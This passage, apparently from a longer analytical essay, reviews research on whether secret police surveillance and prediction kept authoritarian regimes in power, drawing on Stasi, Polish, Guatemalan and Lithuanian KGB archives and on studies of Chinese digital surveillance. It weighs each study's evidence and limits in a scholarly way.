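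The effect on trust is also in dispute. Across all East German counties, people who had lived among more informants trusted strangers slightly more, and the relationship turned negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighboring counties. D'Acunto and colleagues used largely the same informant data and the same survey, though only for heads of household, and found no link between informants and trust or education. They instead found lasting conformity, in that people from heavily watched counties held more mainstream political views, felt more strongly that others controlled their lives, and were less likely to take out loans.

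The informants' effect on emigration is the least certain. IZA, the German research institute that published the first draft of the study by Lichter and colleagues in 2015, called Stasi spying an important driver of East Germany's population decline. The 2016 version of the study, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated that one standard deviation more informants made a county's population 1.2 percent smaller at the end of 1989, when the average loss for the year was 1.5 percent. The 2019 version reported no significant effect on whether people left their home county, and D'Acunto and colleagues found that people from heavily watched counties were less likely to leave East Germany.

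Timing may explain part of the conflict. The survey began in June 1990, so it missed everyone who had fled in the previous year, probably including many of those who hated the Stasi most. Heavier surveillance could have driven out the most determined critics in 1989 and left behind people who were more cautious than average. This is a guess, and the evidence is too weak to treat emigration as an established effect of surveillance.

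### Choosing between informants and machines

Some of these effects may not harm a ruler. Distrust between neighbors and a lack of interest in politics make it harder for people to organize against him. The economic losses appeared in a market economy, where people have to trust strangers to start businesses. East Germany had little private business to lose, but a dictatorship that depends on entrepreneurs would have more reason to worry about such losses.

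Informants harm trust because they are often friends and colleagues, so electronic surveillance might avoid part of the damage. In 2016 Lichter and colleagues wrote that the harm seemed to be independent of the surveillance technology. By 2019 they thought that electronic surveillance would probably do less harm to trust between people, although it could still damage trust in institutions. Their data cannot test this, because they measure surveillance by the number of informants.

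Replacing informants with software could also reduce a ruler's control. People who distrust their phones can leave them at home and talk freely with friends, which they can't do if they suspect their friends of informing. If fear explains much of Steinert's result, police who relied on software could know as much as before and still face more dissent.

Software has the advantage of speed, because police can redirect it to a newly restless town within days, while an officer may need months to recruit someone a suspect trusts.

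Software could also make existing informants more useful by shortening the list of suspects. If a model had screened out half of the people whom the Stasi's preliminary checks later cleared, the Stasi would have had about nine informants per suspect instead of five. But to avoid screening out real opponents too, the model would have had to identify the one suspect in eight whose check led to a full case or a possible recruitment, using only what the Stasi knew before the check began.

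## What the Stasi knew before the regime fell in 1989

By September 1989 the Stasi had informants in all of East Germany's main opposition groups and was tapping the phones of many of their leaders. The Berlin Wall opened in November, and the head of the ruling party resigned in early December. In *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, an edition of the Stasi's secret reports to the party leadership, Münkel (2024) concludes that the leaders' failure to cope did not come from a lack of information. This leaves open what they did lack and whether predictions of individuals' behavior could have supplied it.

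### What the files contained

In a report of June 1, 1989, available in English as GHDI's *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups, nearly all within the Protestant churches. It put the number of participants at about 2,500, or one East German in 6,400. About 600 of these sat on leading committees, and about 60 formed a "hard core". The Stasi named eleven of the 60, including Bärbel Bohley, who helped found the opposition movement New Forum that September, and the pastor Christoph Wonneberger, who coordinated the Monday prayers in Leipzig from which the mass demonstrations grew.

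According to the archive's commentary in the Stasi-Mediathek, these figures are more accurate than the analysts' interpretation, which treated the groups largely as the work of Western enemies. The analysts admitted that attempts to reduce the number of groups had failed, because a new one formed for each that dissolved. Almost all of the report identifies who was involved. It includes a few psychological details, such as the "craving for personal recognition" that the analysts saw in the hard core, but no estimate of what any of these people would do next. The Stasi learned about their plans from informants.

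The Stasi also kept lists of people to arrest in a crisis. Under Directive 1/67, which applied until the end of 1989, officers were to arrest opponents and isolate them in camps if war came, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. A contributor to the journal Zwie-Gespräch (1995) disputed that such camps had covered the country, and wrote that the Stasi would have taken over union holiday homes and buildings used for education and health care. The Stasi seems never to have carried out these plans. On October 8, 1989, its minister, Erich Mielke, told his officers to update the arrest lists, the historian Walter Süß writes in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a Bundesarchiv handbook on the Stasi, but the mass arrests never followed. The lists rested on a forecast that the people named would be dangerous in an emergency, and the Stasi never had occasion to test it.

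The reports on the public mood described groups rather than individuals. On September 9 the analysts wrote that so many people wanted to leave because they could not travel or buy decent goods, the factories were worn out, managers were overbearing, and the media pretended otherwise. Two days later the analysts reported that they could hardly tell party members from anyone else. Münkel finds that, without the ideological padding, these reports give the same causes for the revolution as historians do.

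### Reports that changed nothing

Spiekermann, in *The Stasi and the HV A*, puts the Stasi's surviving files at about 180 kilometers of shelving, and officers may well have overlooked things in them. But the party leaders did not have to read the files, because the Stasi's central analysts wrote 239 reports on domestic affairs for them in 1989. Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 of these before he lost power on October 18, about one every six days, and his handwritten marks show that he looked at them. The minutes of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, refer directly to the reports at only one meeting that year.

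A better explanation is that the leaders did not want to discuss what they read. On September 5 the prime minister, Willi Stoph, asked the Politburo what internal causes were driving the wave of departures. Mielke promised to present them within days. Günter Mittag, who was standing in for the sick Honecker, postponed this indefinitely and ended the discussion. One participant later remembered different people in these roles, but he also remembered somebody stifling the debate.

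The Stasi was also partly responsible. At a 1994 conference recorded in Henke and Engelmann's *Aktenlage* (1995), Süß said that its reports to the party contained many facts but no real analysis, because analysis would have challenged the party's claim to lead. Münkel's edition includes more analysis from the autumn of 1989 than Süß described, but mostly in mood reports that few party leaders saw. The Stasi's chief analyst held back his staff's long October 10 report to Politburo members on the mass demonstrations. Mielke himself misread the danger. In June he told his officers there was no reason for pessimism because NATO was counting on slow erosion rather than a sudden overthrow.

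Forecasts of individuals' behavior would have gone through the same offices to the same readers, and more accurate information is of little use to a ruler who has already decided what it means. Mittag, for example, would probably have seen a list of 10,000 future demonstrators as proof of Western subversion.

### Who would leave through Hungary

Hungary opened its border to Austria for East Germans on September 11. According to Staadt's *Die DDR zuletzt*, the Stasi counted 202,895 people who left East Germany between January 1 and November 6, including 54,720 who fled across the Hungarian border.

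The Stasi's response was the closest it came that autumn to predicting individuals' behavior. Mittag wanted the hole closed without angering party members or most of the population, so officers could not simply ban travel. They examined visa applicants more closely and set up "filtering points" at border crossings, where they tried to pick out likely refugees among the tourists. More than 41,000 people still left illegally in September.

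The result was poor partly because of who was leaving. The Stasi's analysts wrote that many of them had been active in East German public life and most were not hostile to the state. Files on hostile people were therefore of little use for finding them.

Better forecasts could have helped here more directly than anywhere else, because the government could easily act on them by refusing visas. But the forecasts would have had to be very accurate. Suppose that a million people applied and 40,000 of them planned not to return. A model as accurate as the Dutch one that predicted births would have identified about 25,600 of the 40,000 and wrongly flagged 86,400 others. More than three quarters of the people refused would have been planning to come home, and refusing them would have caused the anger Mittag wanted to avoid.

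Even if the Stasi had predicted perfectly who would try to leave, stopping them would have kept 40,000 disappointed people in the country. On October 3 Honecker closed the border with Czechoslovakia to everybody, and people turned back there fought the police in Dresden for days. A selective ban would have caused less anger than the general one, so accurate prediction might have delayed the government's fall by some weeks, but it would not have given anyone a reason to stay.

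### Seventy thousand people in Leipzig

In June 1989 the Stasi counted 2,500 activists in opposition groups across East Germany, a figure that left out sympathizers by design. It had found nearly all of the organized opposition, but it had no list of the people who would join it. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Even if all 2,500 activists had been there, they would have made up less than 4 percent of the crowd. By the end of October the opposition was bringing out more than half a million people in a week, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

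In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), a study of Leipzig's Monday demonstrations, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann explains how residents came to join in. In her account, each resident knew something from experience about how bad the regime was, but not what other people knew. Marching was dangerous, so those who marched gave everyone else credible evidence about their own experience. When the crowd was larger than people at home had expected, some of them concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought and came the next Monday. A crowd of ordinary people revealed much more than a crowd of committed dissidents, whom everyone expected to protest.

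An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that most of the city has had enough of the regime. She believes there is a 50 percent chance that 70,000 people would march if that were true, and a 1 percent chance if it were not. When she learns that 70,000 people marched, her estimate should rise from 20 to 93 percent. If 300 well-known dissidents had marched instead, her estimate should have stayed about the same, because that was about equally likely either way.

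Kuran argues that people hide their views until the opposition looks strong. In Lohmann's account, the turnout also changes what people believe about the regime. Under either account, the Stasi could not have predicted the outcome from files on individuals, because it would have had to predict how each of roughly half a million residents would react to a turnout that nobody knew until the evening.

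Earlier, when the movement was small enough for the police to remove its first activists, the Stasi already had their names but lacked permission to act on them, so prediction might have added little. In 1987 and early 1988 it arrested activists in Berlin, but the state soon released them. Before the local elections of May 7, 1989, it knew in detail about civil rights groups' plans to watch the counting. Mielke ordered that outsiders must not notice any countermeasures, which was impossible in East Berlin, where many Western journalists worked. In Leipzig, out of their sight, officers detained 72 people. The observers still proved that officials had falsified the results. When the Politburo deposed Honecker in October, he remarked that Mielke had always wanted to arrest pastors, and Süß thinks this was probably true.

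After Honecker fell, Mielke tried sorting people by how strongly they opposed the regime. The party was to win back the merely discontented through "dialogue", while the Stasi infiltrated the organizations of committed opponents and paralyzed them from within. This was a crude attempt to tailor the response to the person. One regional party secretary reported that the dialogue meetings were turning into trials, with the comrades as defendants. With better profiles, the party could have identified which citizens were open to persuasion, but by then it had nothing to offer that would persuade them.

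### The order that did not come

The party, the police and the Stasi in Leipzig had intended to break up the march of October 9 by force. The crowd was so large that they could not judge the consequences, and the local leaders would not take the risk without explicit backing from Berlin. Egon Krenz, the party's secretary for security, should have given it, but he was busy with the struggle inside the leadership, trying to force Honecker to change course. No backing came, and the march went ahead peacefully.

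A government's control depends on people willing to give orders and others willing to carry them out. In Dresden, where the fighting had gone on since early October, more citizens joined in each day and the police and Stasi men became increasingly demoralized. After five days, the regional party chief, Hans Modrow, and the city's mayor agreed to a peaceful settlement with the help of clergymen, despite the local Stasi chief's resistance.

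If officials in Leipzig had correctly forecast a turnout of 70,000, they might have asked for more troops, or they might have given up sooner. For either decision, a forecast of the total would have been enough, without the marchers' names.

The outcome depended on perhaps a dozen men, so knowing in advance that Modrow would compromise or that Krenz would hesitate might have helped Honecker more than files on every activist in Leipzig. But he would have had to get that forecast from Mielke, who had learned of Krenz's plan by October 8 and did not block it. At the meeting that removed Honecker on October 17, Mielke said that they couldn't start shooting with tanks. A secret police force can't protect a ruler by predicting betrayal if its chief has changed sides.

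The evidence from Leipzig shows reluctance among the people who would have had to order the police to fire. No such order came, so whether the police would have obeyed one is unknown. In Beijing in June 1989, China's leaders gave the order to fire and their soldiers obeyed.

### The loss of Soviet backing

In 1980 Honecker told the Polish ambassador that force had proved effective against "counterrevolution" in 1953, 1956 and 1968. Soviet force decided the matter in each of those years. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was letting the Soviet Union's smaller allies choose their own course, and on October 7 he told the East German Politburo that change was urgent. At the end of October security officials considered declaring a state of emergency, but Krenz, by then party leader, was unwilling, and Gorbachev had strongly advised against it.

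Predicting what East German citizens would do could not have restored Soviet support. The loss of that support also underlies two of the other explanations, since Hungary could open its border only because Moscow allowed it, and officials in Leipzig and Berlin had less reason to risk bloodshed without Soviet troops to back them.

### The limits of one case

These pressures came together within about ten weeks, so the case can't show how much each contributed. The marches might have faded if the Hungarian border had stayed closed, or the economy might have brought the government down a few years later anyway. Communist governments with very different police forces also lost power in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia at about this time, which suggests causes beyond any one country's secret police.

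The Stasi's knowledge of individuals may still have helped the regime before it collapsed. After four decades of dictatorship, the organized opposition had only about 2,500 people. Spiekermann thinks intelligence services can prolong the life of a regime but cannot stop people from losing trust in its leaders. At the conference that Henke and Engelmann recorded, the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle noted that the large industrial combines, where the Stasi had its own offices and many informants, were especially quiet during the upheavals of 1989. He thought the informants were one reason. Workers there may have had other reasons to keep quiet, such as good jobs. But if he was right, close surveillance was still holding people back in some workplaces while it was failing to prevent protests in the streets.

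## Evidence from other secret police archives

In 1981 about a quarter of all Poles belonged to Solidarity, an independent trade union that the communist government had failed to prevent. Poland's secret police followed the Soviet model, as the Stasi did, and ran a large network of informants. Two researchers who studied Polish files concluded that surveillance had made protest more likely, which would mean that watching citizens more closely can weaken a government's control.

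### Whether surveillance provoked protest in Poland

In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2024), Hager and Krakowski corrected their 2022 study, which made this claim. The study covered the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, in southern Poland. For each one, they counted the secret police officers who served there and the strikes that Solidarity's supporters held between 1980 and 1986, 276 in all. They also used records from 1975 to 1979 to measure a quieter kind of resistance, which they called sabotage. This meant getting little done on the Saturdays when the state made people work without pay. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

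Police tend to post officers where they expect trouble, so Hager and Krakowski looked for something that affected surveillance but did not depend on expected unrest. They used the Catholic clergy. In the 1950s the secret police induced some priests to spy on their parishes. These priests passed on compromising secrets from confession, which officers used to blackmail parishioners into informing. In one region the network grew from two informants to 14 within two months. The Church assigned priests mostly to fill vacancies and had no reason to send corruptible ones to rebellious towns, so the priests could serve as an instrumental variable. With this method, Hager and Krakowski again found that places with more officers had more protest and less sabotage.

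Dissidents' own accounts suggested two reasons, anger and mistrust. In 62 testimonies, anger was the emotion most closely tied to words about surveillance. The writer Leopold Tyrmand found it "highly mobilizing" that an officer knew his past movements better than he did. Mistrust mattered because anyone might be an informant, so opponents of the government had to prove that they were not. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, the opposition group inside it suspected him of working for the police and let him in only after he took part in a public hunger strike. In Kuran's theory, fear makes people hide their views, but the fear of looking like an informant pushed Świtoń to show his.

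The correction removes much of the statistical support for this account. The first stage of the calculation uses corrupted priests to predict how many officers a town had, and the second uses that predicted number to explain protest. Hager and Krakowski had included controls, such as local wealth and the strength of the state, in the first stage but not the second. When they included them in both, the estimated increase in protest from one more officer fell from 0.154 to 0.038 standard deviations. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.050, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small reduction in protest to an increase of about 0.14. The estimated reduction in sabotage grew from 0.128 to 0.171, with a standard error of 0.048, and remains statistically significant.

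Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected model is only one of several pieces of evidence and rests on few observations, 216 municipalities in the case of protest. They are right that it doesn't disprove their claim. In their original year-by-year comparison, municipalities that gained officers also tended to have more protests. But governments send officers to places where strikes are spreading, and the analysis using priests was supposed to rule out that explanation.

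The testimonies are good evidence that surveillance angered some people, but they come from dissidents, who had not given up. People whom the police frightened into silence left fewer memoirs. Friends of one union member, Janusz Wiśniewski, described him as paralyzed by fear after he first met the secret police, and he stopped working for the union. Surveillance plausibly backfired in Poland, but the evidence no longer shows that it did so on balance.

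The evidence that sabotage fell is stronger, but the cause is unclear. Hager and Krakowski think that Solidarity's leaders kept their members disciplined to give the state no excuse for violence. But the Saturday records end in 1979, a year before Solidarity existed. Earlier opposition groups might have done the same, though they were much smaller. A simpler explanation is that people shirk less when they think someone is watching. Hager and Krakowski doubt this, partly because sabotage was also lower in places where officers had no orders to monitor it. However, the workers would not have known the officers' orders.

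These data don't measure prediction. The number of officers indicates how many people the police could watch, which mostly helps them find opponents.

The Polish testimonies do suggest that a psychological profile might provoke people if they learn what is in it. Tyrmand was furious because he learned what the police knew about him, down to his favorite underpants. In *Does Surveillance Work?*, a summary published on the blog Broadstreet before the correction, Hager and Krakowski argued that digital surveillance is less likely to provoke resistance because it is better hidden and does not make people suspect their friends. Police who kept a profile like Tyrmand's secret would avoid angering him, but they could not use it to frighten him.

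### Choosing whom to recruit

The campaign to recruit priests was an attempt to predict how individuals would behave. According to Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2019), in *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration*, the government wanted about 1,000 sympathizers among the clergy, roughly a tenth of all priests. Officers used a crude psychological profile to guess who would cooperate. They looked for priests in open conflict with their bishops and for survivors of Nazi concentration camps, whom they expected to feel grateful to the communists for their liberation. To find out how good the guesses were, researchers would need to know how many priests fitted the profile and refused.

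Infiltration depended on the place as well as the person. It was easier in areas where the population had changed after the war, such as the former German territories, where Poles had replaced expelled Germans. Parishioners there did not know each other well and the Church's leadership was weak. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches found that weak local institutions explained the pattern better than economic development or the legacy of earlier empires. Using seven surveys from the last years of communism, they also found that infiltration had affected people's attitudes to the government more than their trust in the Church or their attendance at services. They infer that most parishioners never found out about the infiltration.

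These findings complicate the study of Upper Silesia. If corrupted priests were more common where newcomers had replaced the old population, those places may have differed in other ways that affected protest 30 years later. Hager and Krakowski found that places with and without corrupted priests were similar in a Prussian census, but it dates from 1871, more than 70 years before the resettlement. They also found no difference in resistance during the 1940s, which is more reassuring.

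The other complication is that priests who preached the government's message may have changed their parishioners' politics directly, as well as helping the police recruit informants. That would probably have reduced protest, in which case surveillance itself could have provoked more protest than the corrected estimate suggests.

Officers' careers also affected how many informants Poland had. Thomson (2023), in *The bureaucratic politics of authoritarian repression*, studied a 1975 reform that divided the country's 17 districts into 49. Each new district needed its own secret police office, which created senior posts and more rivals for promotion. The reform at first reduced the number of informants, which alarmed the agency's leaders, and local chiefs then came under pressure to recruit.

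Thomson compared areas that gained many offices with areas that gained few, before and after the reform. The number of informants grew faster where there were more new offices, even though the population and territory under surveillance stayed the same. The effect was about as large as that of a nationwide wave of unrest in June 1976. A reorganization may therefore lead a secret police force to recruit as many informants as a real threat would.

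An officer who wants a promotion benefits from registering an informant even if that person has nothing to report. Every study that uses the number of informants to measure what the police knew, including those on East Germany, may therefore overstate it. Officers would have the same incentive to inflate their numbers under a predictive system if their superiors judged them by how many people they flagged.

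### Early and late repression in Guatemala

In Poland, the police had failed to stop an organization from forming and by 1980 were dealing with open strikes. The political scientist Christopher Sullivan used Guatemalan police records to study whether the stage at which police act matters. The files of the Guatemalan National Police were discovered only in 2005 and contain almost eighty million pages, according to the University of Oregon Libraries' *Guatemala's National Police Historical Archive*.

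Sullivan (2016), in *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations*, studied Guatemala from 1975 to 1985, during its civil war. He compared repression of the hidden work that builds an organization, such as holding meetings, training members and raising money, with repression of open challenges to the government. Dissent fell significantly after the police targeted the hidden work, and rose after they targeted open challenges.

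A second study, *Undermining Resistance* (Sullivan 2016), found that the police anticipated which groups would challenge the government by watching for this kind of organizing, and that they aimed early repression at groups with radical demands. The police were forecasting what groups would do, based on preparations already under way. In the example of the schoolteacher and her petition, the Guatemalan method would have worked only once she had gathered her four friends.

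Dissent may have risen because the movements were already growing. The police meet open protest mainly when a movement is growing, and such a movement will probably hold more protests whatever the police do. Sullivan tried to deal with this in a supplement to the first study by using the share of abuses in each municipality that human rights groups had documented in the previous six months. The Guatemalan government feared losing foreign aid and loans, so it changed its methods when abuses became public, and he argued that the reports had little other influence on dissent. The results agreed with his main findings.

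Sullivan acknowledges that the human rights reports used in this test do not separate the two kinds of repression, that attacks on underground groups leave fewer witnesses, and that the reports may have encouraged activists directly. The first step of the calculation is also unstable, because more documentation is associated with less repression of organizing a month later in one version and with more in another. The main finding is believable, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the ordinary comparisons between places and months.

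The finding from Guatemala is also limited as evidence about milder governments, which may break up an organization with a warning or a rumor rather than by killing its leaders. An army officer told an interviewer that the government now preferred paying squatters off to having them "cleansed", because the foreign press was watching and the country needed loans. Twelve leaders of the squatters' movement were later abducted, and their bodies were found in garbage bags in the city dump.

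### Warnings in Soviet Lithuania

The KGB, the Soviet secret police, warned people who had committed minor political offenses and kept count of the warnings. It called the practice *profilaktika*, a word borrowed from medicine. An officer summoned the person, discussed the offense and explained what would happen if it continued. The officer expected the person to admit a mistake and promise to change.

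An account published by Stanford's Hoover Institution describes a typical case. In October 1978 the KGB in Vilnius summoned Algirdas Aulas, a 34-year-old section head at an electronics design bureau who had access to top secret documents. An informer had reported him for telling anti-Soviet jokes and praising the American way of life, and the KGB had assigned other informers to confirm the report.

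Harrison (2015) reports in *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour* that the Soviet police chief, Genrikh Yagoda, in 1934 set the goal of preventing crimes. But the police lacked the means to identify likely offenders, and under Stalin prevention came to mean imprisoning and killing people who might become enemies. The KGB adopted warnings as a general method in the late 1950s. By then it had more practice at watching individuals, but the change also depended on politics, since Stalin was dead and his successors wanted less violence.

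In October 1975 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, sent the party leadership figures for the whole Soviet Union.

| | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|
| People warned | 58,298 | 63,108 |
| Warned people who later went on trial | 100 | 50 |
| All prosecutions for state crimes | 2,456 | 2,423 |

Only about one in 800 of the people the KGB warned later went on trial. In Lithuania, the KGB warned 2,987 people over the same eight years, or about one resident in 1,050, twice the rate for the Soviet Union as a whole. It reported that only nine of the 885 people it interviewed there in the 18 months from January 1973 needed a second warning.

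Andropov treated these numbers as proof that prevention worked, but the table doesn't distinguish people whom a warning deterred from people who were never going to commit a crime. If one in 100 of those warned would otherwise have ended up on trial, the warnings prevented about 1,060 of roughly 1,210 trials. If the figure was one in 800, they prevented none.

Prosecutions for state crimes had also fallen by more than half since 1959–62, and Andropov credited part of the drop to warnings. But the KGB chose whether to warn or prosecute someone, so it could reduce prosecutions by warning people it would once have charged.

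The table allows a rough test of whether the KGB was warning the right people. Over the eight years, there was about one prosecution for state crimes for every 50,000 Soviet residents, so people who had received a warning were about 60 times more likely than average to go on trial. The warnings therefore narrowed down the population very well, but only 150 of the 4,879 prosecutions, or 3 percent, were of people the KGB had warned in those years.

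The KGB had not overlooked everyone in the other 97 percent. Many cases involved smuggling, currency dealing or illegal border crossing, and the KGB prosecuted people it considered committed enemies without having a chat with them first. But even if all 150 had been tried for treason or anti-Soviet agitation, they would have made up only a tenth of the prosecutions for those two crimes.

### How the KGB found the people it warned

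Nazrullaeva and Harrison (2024), in *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior*, used 359 Lithuanian KGB documents to study 790 people who received warnings in the late 1950s and the 1970s. Most were young men with ordinary jobs or still at school. The KGB kept a card index of people it considered risky because of their past, such as those the Soviet authorities had imprisoned, deported or stripped of property. Few of the 790 had such a past. Among those warned in the late 1950s, about 8 percent had a conviction and about 6 percent had been deported. Among those warned in the 1970s, the shares were about 7 percent and 2 percent.

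The KGB mostly found people through what they had already said or done, not by predicting their behavior. Informers or intercepted letters and calls revealed that they had told a joke, written a leaflet, passed on news from foreign radio or met foreign sailors. A profile based on family and criminal history would have missed most of them. Former prisoners may still have been likelier than other Lithuanians to offend, which can't be checked because the census did not count them. Such a profile could therefore have been of some use, but it would have been a poor substitute for informers.

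The KGB's warnings rested on a prediction that minor misconduct could lead to serious crime and could spread. Nazrullaeva and Harrison found that by the 1970s, the reports focused less on re-educating the offender and more on "unhealthy" remarks and the people who heard them. If the aim was to protect the listeners, it hardly mattered whether the speaker would ever have done anything worse. The KGB could achieve its aim of stopping such remarks at work even if it was wrong about nearly everyone it warned.

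This is a problem for Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument that false positives weaken a government. A private warning took few resources and left the person at home and at work, with a lot to lose. It probably caused resentment too, but it also taught people to hide that resentment, so the files would be unlikely to record it.

Harrison thinks the warnings worked through fear. In nearly all the records he read, the person moved within one conversation from shock and denial to accepting the KGB's criticism. People learned that someone they trusted had betrayed them, and they knew the KGB could affect their home, job, travel and children's education. The warnings required private information and power over people's lives, but very little insight into personality. The records may overstate how well the warnings worked, because the officers who wrote them knew how the conversations were supposed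 to end.

The best test of the method came in May 1972, after a young man set himself on fire in a public square in Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city. Between 3,000 and 3,500 people, mostly young, joined two days of disorder. The police arrested 400 on the first day and beat many on the second. The KGB then had eight of the detainees tried and imprisoned for one to three years, choosing them partly because they had been among the first to gather or had marched in the front row. About 40 people in all received formal punishments. Most of the others got preventive conversations, and many students lost their places at school or college.

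Granovetter's theory implies choosing the people who gather first. The KGB did roughly this, but identified them only after the event. There was no further mass disorder, although small incidents broke out in a dozen other towns. Harrison credits the warnings, but the beatings, arrests and expulsions must also have contributed, and the record offers no way to separate their effects.

The method also depended on people believing the threat. The KGB issued 15,000 to 16,000 warnings a year across the Soviet Union between 1975 and 1985. The number dropped under Mikhail Gorbachev to a few hundred a year by 1989, when Lithuanians were openly resisting Soviet rule.

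### Secret police and protest across countries

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024), the only study to compare secret police forces across many dictatorships, found that countries had less protest when they had such a force. It covered 111 countries without democratic government between 1962 and 2010, and compared each country's years with and without a secret police force. Protest was 0.27 points lower in the years with one, on a scale that combines eight datasets. That difference is larger than the drop in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty election in 1994.

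Choulis and colleagues' result seems to contradict Hager and Krakowski's original article, which reported that countries with more surveillance had more protest in the 1980s. But the two comparisons measure different things. Hager and Krakowski scored how American human rights reports described surveillance, and diplomats may write more about surveillance when a country is in turmoil. Choulis and colleagues recorded only whether an organization existed, so their result can't show whether police who knew more prevented more protest.

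Choulis and colleagues' definition also requires that the force use violent methods such as torture or indefinite detention, so the lower level of protest could come from information, terror or both. New dictators may also abolish or replace their predecessor's secret police just after the predecessor falls, when protest is likely to be high. When Choulis and colleagues compared only years within the same regime, the estimate became less precise, which suggests that part of the result depends on changes of regime.

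### What the files leave out

Most secret police files stay closed unless the government that made them falls. The KGB's central records in Moscow are still shut, but researchers can read those in Lithuania because the country broke with its communist elite. Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon compared state security in communist Bulgaria and Ba'athist Iraq after both governments had fallen. The evidence therefore comes mainly from police forces that failed in the end. It will not include a force that has kept its government in power for 70 years, so the archives may make surveillance look less effective than it is.

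Officers also destroy files when their regime falls. Hager and Krakowski wrote in Broadstreet that the Stasi destroyed most of its files, which is hard to reconcile with the 180 kilometers that survive. But even a modest loss can mislead researchers if officers started with the papers most damaging to themselves.

Officers had reasons to make themselves look good in the surviving files. Andropov was reporting his own agency's success to the people who controlled its budget. A former Polish officer's account has led some scholars to suspect that secret police invented reports to look busy. Nazrullaeva and Harrison do not think this happened much in Lithuania. Senior officers there constantly criticized their subordinates for recruiting useless informers and ignoring warning signs, but not for making things up, and they sometimes used one informer to check another. This makes individual reports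 somewhat more credible, but it does less to support the reported success rates, which senior officers had their own reasons to inflate.

The most serious gap in the evidence on prediction is the lack of data on people the police left alone. Testing whether the KGB's choice of whom to warn predicted behavior would require a comparison group of people who told the same jokes but were never summoned. The Lithuanian documents may already contain part of such a group, since they name more than 1,800 civilians besides the informers, including some whom the KGB watched closely but did not warn. Tracing what those people did next would be slow, and the KGB presumably had reasons for treating them differently, but it would show whether the people it warned were really the ones to worry about.

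## Measured effects of digital surveillance

Researchers can study digital surveillance in China while its government is still in power, whereas secret police archives usually open only after a government has fallen. Researchers can compare places that had a technology with places that did not, because the Chinese police installed new systems in some places years before others and the finance ministry keeps a database of what local governments buy.

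### Databases, cameras and arrests in China

Xu tested his theory that better surveillance leads a ruler to arrest more people and spend less on welfare. China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a nationwide police surveillance system, in 1998. By the end of its first phase in 2005, local police had a database of residents' photos, addresses and household members, and another of people to watch closely. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports scanned identity cards. Software searched websites for sensitive words, and police could trace a post to the resident who wrote it. In the second phase, the ministry added street cameras in about 50 counties by 2008, another 130 by 2010 and another 470 by 2012.

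Almost all of this helps the police find people. The keyword software came closest to forecasting because it warned of growing discontent, but it did not predict what individual residents would do.

For the first phase, Xu measured each county's spending on police, prosecutors and courts between 1994 and 2007. For the cameras, he counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, using a database kept by a United States government commission. He estimated the effects both by difference-in-differences and by adjusting for each county's spending or arrests the year before, in case past repression had influenced where the systems were installed. If either method's assumptions hold, the true effect should lie between the two estimates.

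| Effect of surveillance | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | 11.6% higher | 3.6% higher |
| Political prisoners per county per year | 0.095 more | 0.084 more |
| The same, without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing | 0.109 more | 0.042 more |

A third method, which gave more weight to comparison counties with similar past spending trends, yielded an estimated 6.9 percent rise in security spending.

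The average county had 0.13 recorded political prisoners a year, so an increase of nearly 0.1 is large relative to the average. But it amounts to about one extra prisoner per county per decade, or roughly 60 a year across all the counties with cameras. The true number is probably higher, since the database includes only cases that human rights groups heard about.

The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on prisoners. Xu used a list of about 40 prefectures, the administrative level above the county, that the ministry had honored for excellent work on the first phase to infer which places had finished it early. Police departments that win awards may also be good at winning larger budgets. His spending data end only two years after the first phase ended. To study the cameras, he could use three waves of installation. The ministry spread the pilot counties fairly evenly across the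 provinces, past arrests did not predict which counties it chose, and arrests had followed nearly the same path in both groups before the last wave.

By 2017 the camera counties no longer had more prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but he could not test either idea. The other counties may also have been catching up, because the pilots were meant to show them how the cameras worked.

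Welfare spending grew more slowly in places with the first-phase system, leaving a shortfall of about 31 million yuan a year per county. Agricultural spending lagged by another ten million, while security spending rose by about 29 million more than elsewhere. Xu argues that the police budget did not simply crowd out welfare, since the shortfall in other spending was larger than the extra money for security.

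The results for public services are more mixed. After the cameras arrived, counties with them had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, but there was no clear difference in welfare centers or school enrollment. Their oil crop harvests were also about 11 percent smaller, which Xu takes as a sign of less government support for farming. But street cameras seem unlikely to have had so large an effect on harvests. Pilot counties may instead have been building on farmland faster than other counties, although Xu controlled for population and for the size of farming and industry.

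Xu measured repression and welfare, not dissent, so his results do not show whether counties with the systems had fewer protests.

Xu also cites a case from Venezuela that involved no forecasting. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and gave officials the list through a simple computer program. The listed voters' earnings later fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The voters had already revealed their views, so the government only had to identify them, and it could punish them through their jobs without arresting anyone.

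### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether surveillance reduces unrest. They collected almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial recognition. One 2018 contract, signed by a city police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

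The data on unrest cover 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. They come from GDELT, a database whose software extracts events from news reports around the world and sorts them by type.

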